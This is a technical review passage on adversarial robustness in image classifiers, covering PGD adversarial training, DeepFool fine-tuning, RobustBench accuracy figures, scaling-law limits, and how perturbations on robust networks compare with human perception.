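If people and networks respond to some of the same patterns, they might also draw the lines between classes in similar places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* for adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, whose perturbations tend to look more meaningful to people. The researchers used an image generator, rather than small changes to photographs, to create 1,008 pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed. One might call a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels.

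The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in each comparison always gave opposite answers. Their low figures are therefore weaker evidence against them than they seem, but the test does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

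A fairer comparison tested 17 other robust classifiers, none of which had been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, considerably less than the 81.3% of the time that people agreed with each other.

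## Can training make the smallest change visible?

People recognise pictures after changes far larger than those that fool an ordinary network, so it is possible to recognise objects without being fooled by such small changes. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples computed against it, can make the smallest change that fools the network several times larger, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The best adversarially trained network still fails on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images within the standard limit on the size of the change.

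### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the worst loss that an adversary could cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + r, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimum is training. One training step works as follows:

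1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Start from a random point within ε of each image and run a few steps of PGD against the current weights.
3. Keep the correct labels, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images.
4. Move the weights a little against this gradient, then attack the next batch with the new weights.

Training on the worst perturbation for the current weights might not lower the worst-case loss, because the new weights may have a different worst perturbation. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives the right direction for lowering that loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. In practice, the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

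Adversarial training raises the first weight and lowers the second in the tilted classifier from Tanay and Griffin's explanation. The classifier's score is x₁ + 10x₂, and it labels a whale at (1, 0) correctly, but lowering both coordinates by just over 0.09 fools it. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the worst perturbation moves the whale to (0.8, −0.2), where the score is −1.2. Suppose the loss is log(1 + e^(−score)) and the step size is 1. One step of adversarial training, which uses the perturbed point, changes the weights from (1, 10) to (1.61, 9.85). One step of ordinary training, which uses the original point, changes them to (1.27, 10). The second weight stays at 10 because x₂ is zero for this whale. After three steps, fooling the adversarially trained classifier takes a change of 0.21, which exceeds the budget, while a change of 0.14 fools the ordinarily trained one.

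### The first results

Szegedy and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples in 2013, but their L-BFGS attack was too slow for extensive experiments. The fast gradient sign method made such training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original digit and the loss on its perturbed version. With ε = 0.25, the network's error rate on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network trained for longer averaged 0.78%. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

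The network was probably less robust than the 17.9% suggests, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε, networks trained on one-step examples learn to handle that narrow set but have no resistance to PGD. Their own networks, trained with PGD, did much better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST (ε = 0.3) and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255). The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

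The size of the network mattered too. When they trained a very small network against PGD, it gave every digit the same label, although it could learn the digits from ordinary images. They attribute this to the boundary, which needs a more complicated shape to separate whole boxes of altered images than to separate only the original images.

### Fine-tuning on DeepFool's perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a lighter version in 2015. They trained finished networks for five more passes through the data, using only perturbed images. With DeepFool's perturbations, the average minimal distance grew by about 50% on MNIST and by about 40% for Network in Network on CIFAR-10. The distance sometimes shrank when the perturbations came from the fast gradient sign method instead. The table shows the error rates on ordinary test images.

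| Network | Before | After DeepFool examples | After fast-gradient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. suspected that the fast-gradient perturbations were too large. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by two and by three before fine-tuning, and the resulting networks were less robust. Some of the enlarged perturbations actually turn a 1 into a 7. The training label is still "1", so the network learns to call a 7 a 1.

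This explanation fits the digits better than the photographs. For Network in Network, the fast-gradient perturbations changed no value by more than about 2.4% of the image's largest value, which would rarely change what a photograph shows. The error rate still nearly doubled. Overfitting to one-step examples, which Mądry and colleagues described later, may better explain the result for photographs.

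The gains were also small in absolute terms. A 40% increase takes Network in Network's average minimal distance from 2.3% of the image's length to about 3.2%. These measurements came from DeepFool, and later attacks found smaller perturbations.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks. The table gives the most robust network in each category. Its last column shows how much less accurate the defended networks are on unperturbed images, on average, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

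| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same network, unperturbed images | Average accuracy cost, all defended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which classified 94.8% of unperturbed images correctly and none correctly under attack at 8/255. All four records in the table date from 2024, as does the newest network Bunzel found in RobustBench.

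The drops in accuracy are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture instead of an identical one. For ImageNet, where every comparison uses an identical architecture, the drop is still 8.5 points. It seems to be shrinking, since the average accuracy of defended ImageNet networks on unperturbed images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

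Much of the progress probably comes from larger networks and more data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares training methods on a small network, PreActResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, a method from 2020 reaches 81.1% accuracy on unperturbed images and 50.1% under AutoAttack. A method from 2023 reaches 81.9% and 49.4%, a small gain in accuracy and a similar loss in robustness.

Training a network to be robust can lower its ordinary accuracy, probably in part because the network has to stop using non-robust features, which do help to predict labels. But accuracy doesn't have to fall at every perturbation size, because training with small perturbations improved it both in DeepFool fine-tuning and in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments.

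Training under one norm may also give little protection under another. Scionis and colleagues tested two ResNet-18 networks from the same earlier paper. Against AutoAttack, the network trained under ℓ∞ had a robust accuracy of 57.6% at the usual ℓ∞ budget but only 5.3% at the usual ℓ1 budget. The network trained under ℓ2 had 44.1% and 43.1% at the same two budgets.

### How large is the smallest change on a trained network?

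If an attack at ε fails on more than half of the images, the median distance it would find is larger than ε. For the record holders, that median is more than eight brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and more than four on ImageNet. In Redgrave and Czajka's experiment, a single step fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every bird photograph, and people detected most changes of four steps. Adversarial training can therefore make the smallest ℓ∞ change visible on many images, at least to people who are looking for it.

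Under ℓ2 the result is less encouraging. On ImageNet, SuperDeepFool's median perturbation had a length of 0.80 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about nine times the length for an ordinary one. In a 224 by 224 colour image, that is a root-mean-square change of only about half a brightness step. Scionis and colleagues tested ten defended ImageNet networks with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, or about two steps per value, and the most robust kept only 31.3% of its answers correct. The median smallest change for each of the ten is therefore less than two steps per value. A viewer could easily miss such a change unless it was concentrated in a small part of the image.

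Less is known about vision-language encoders such as CLIP. Salvatore and colleagues studied an ordinary CLIP model by generating inputs that it matched strongly to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". These inputs varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, while real images of such a scene varied in about 20. A string of random letters gave about the same result as a meaningful phrase. They argue from geometry that every image should be close to an input that CLIP matches to any given phrase. This suggests that the smallest changes that fool CLIP are very small, but it doesn't measure them.

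*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts a vision-language model by training its prompts on adversarial examples. On a collection of pet photographs, the adapted model had a robust accuracy of 68.9% at 4/255, so the median distance the attacks would find is more than four steps. The test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both versions of Auto-PGD, so the full set might lower this figure. The training perturbations were no larger than one step, so this much resistance at four steps is surprising and worth checking with other attacks.

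### Would more data and computation be enough?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far adversarial training could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, which came from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

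loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. The formula also predicted the losses for two image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it.

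The formula suggested that earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of data they used. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million weights beat an earlier record holder with 267 million. The largest run used 500 million samples, mostly synthetic, and raised the record for robust accuracy from 71.1% to 73.7%.

Further gains seem to require far more computation. Training against a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. The best network took just over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰. They predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images.

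That extrapolates from one family of architectures to almost a billion times more computation than anyone had tried. A different architecture or training method could change the constants, including E. So far the record has moved only to 75.3%, with a network of the same design and a modification added after training.

#### People on the same images

To find out where the last 10% might come from, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 altered test images that their best network had misclassified. Assuming people would get all the other altered images right, the team members' average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

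The agreement is striking, but the human figure is rough. The images are small and blurry, and the three people also made mistakes on the unperturbed versions. By the reported averages, perhaps a third of their errors would have happened without any perturbation. On the other hand, 90.5% could be too high, because the attack searched only for perturbations that fooled the network and may have missed some that would have changed people's answers too.

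Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images (7.3% of the test set) invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers got it right or one person did so with high confidence. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%.

### Perturbations that show another class

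For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they clearly show an object of the wrong class. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' prediction that perturbations on adversarially trained networks should move an image more directly towards the new class.

Other experiments support this. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found in 2023 that perturbations fool people more easily if the attacked network has had robust training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier test, on digits and CIFAR-10, in which people were shown images on which two networks disagreed. When only one network was adversarially trained, people tended to agree with that one. When both were, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images.

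Adversarial training may not be the only way to get such perturbations. Khan and colleagues report that adversarial examples against classifiers that compare an image with stored examples look like blends with the target class. Their own network of this kind, trained to limit its Lipschitz constant, kept about 53% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.2. Mądry and colleagues reached 89% at a larger ε of 0.3, but their training takes much more computation.

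The deceptive images don't show that the *smallest* perturbation resembles another class. AutoAttack accepts any perturbation within the budget, so a smaller version of the same perturbation might already fool the network while people still see the original object. Testing this would require running a minimum-norm attack on the same network and showing people the results. Salvatore and colleagues also found that images generated to suit a class looked right to people only for the most robust networks, and only for the few classes whose inputs varied in the fewest directions.

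### When a network ignores a real change

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its label when the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues called this excessive invariance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues argued in 2020 that defences against small perturbations can make it worse, because they train a network to ignore all changes within ε, even those that alter the object.

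Geometry limits how robust an accurate network can be. If a network correctly labels two images that have different labels and are a distance d apart, its decision boundary crosses the line between them, so their minimal distances add up to at most d. In Goodfellow's example, a 7 and a 9 are 3.2 apart under ℓ2, so at least one of them has a minimal distance of 1.6 or less. A network that labels every image within 4 of the 7 as a "7" must misclassify the 9.

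Standard tests count this mistake as a success because they assume the correct label never changes within the budget. Mądry and colleagues report that their MNIST network, trained under ℓ∞, stayed quite accurate under ℓ2 attacks of size 4.5, and add that such changes could confuse even a person. Some of that accuracy may come from ignoring real changes to the digit, and some from a weak attack, since the later SuperDeepFool attack fooled a defended MNIST network at a median ℓ2 distance of only 1.37. Both may apply, because the same network can be too sensitive in one direction and not sensitive enough in another.

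This makes the choice of ε important. Goodfellow and colleagues reason that a classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than the precision of the camera or the image file, which gives ε a lower limit. They used a much larger ε of 0.25 for MNIST because its pixels are nearly all either ink or background, so people can still read the digits. But ε can also be too large. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, because an adversary who can change every pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could recover the original label.

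No single ε between these limits suits every image. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 leaves most objects recognisable but is enough to turn some into a different class. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing these invalid images, whose correct label has changed, from the test, and call for attacks that produce only valid ones. Removing images is easier, but which images to remove depends on the network under attack, because attacks on different networks produce different perturbations. Limiting attacks to valid images would require a reliable way to tell when the correct label has changed, which for now means asking people.
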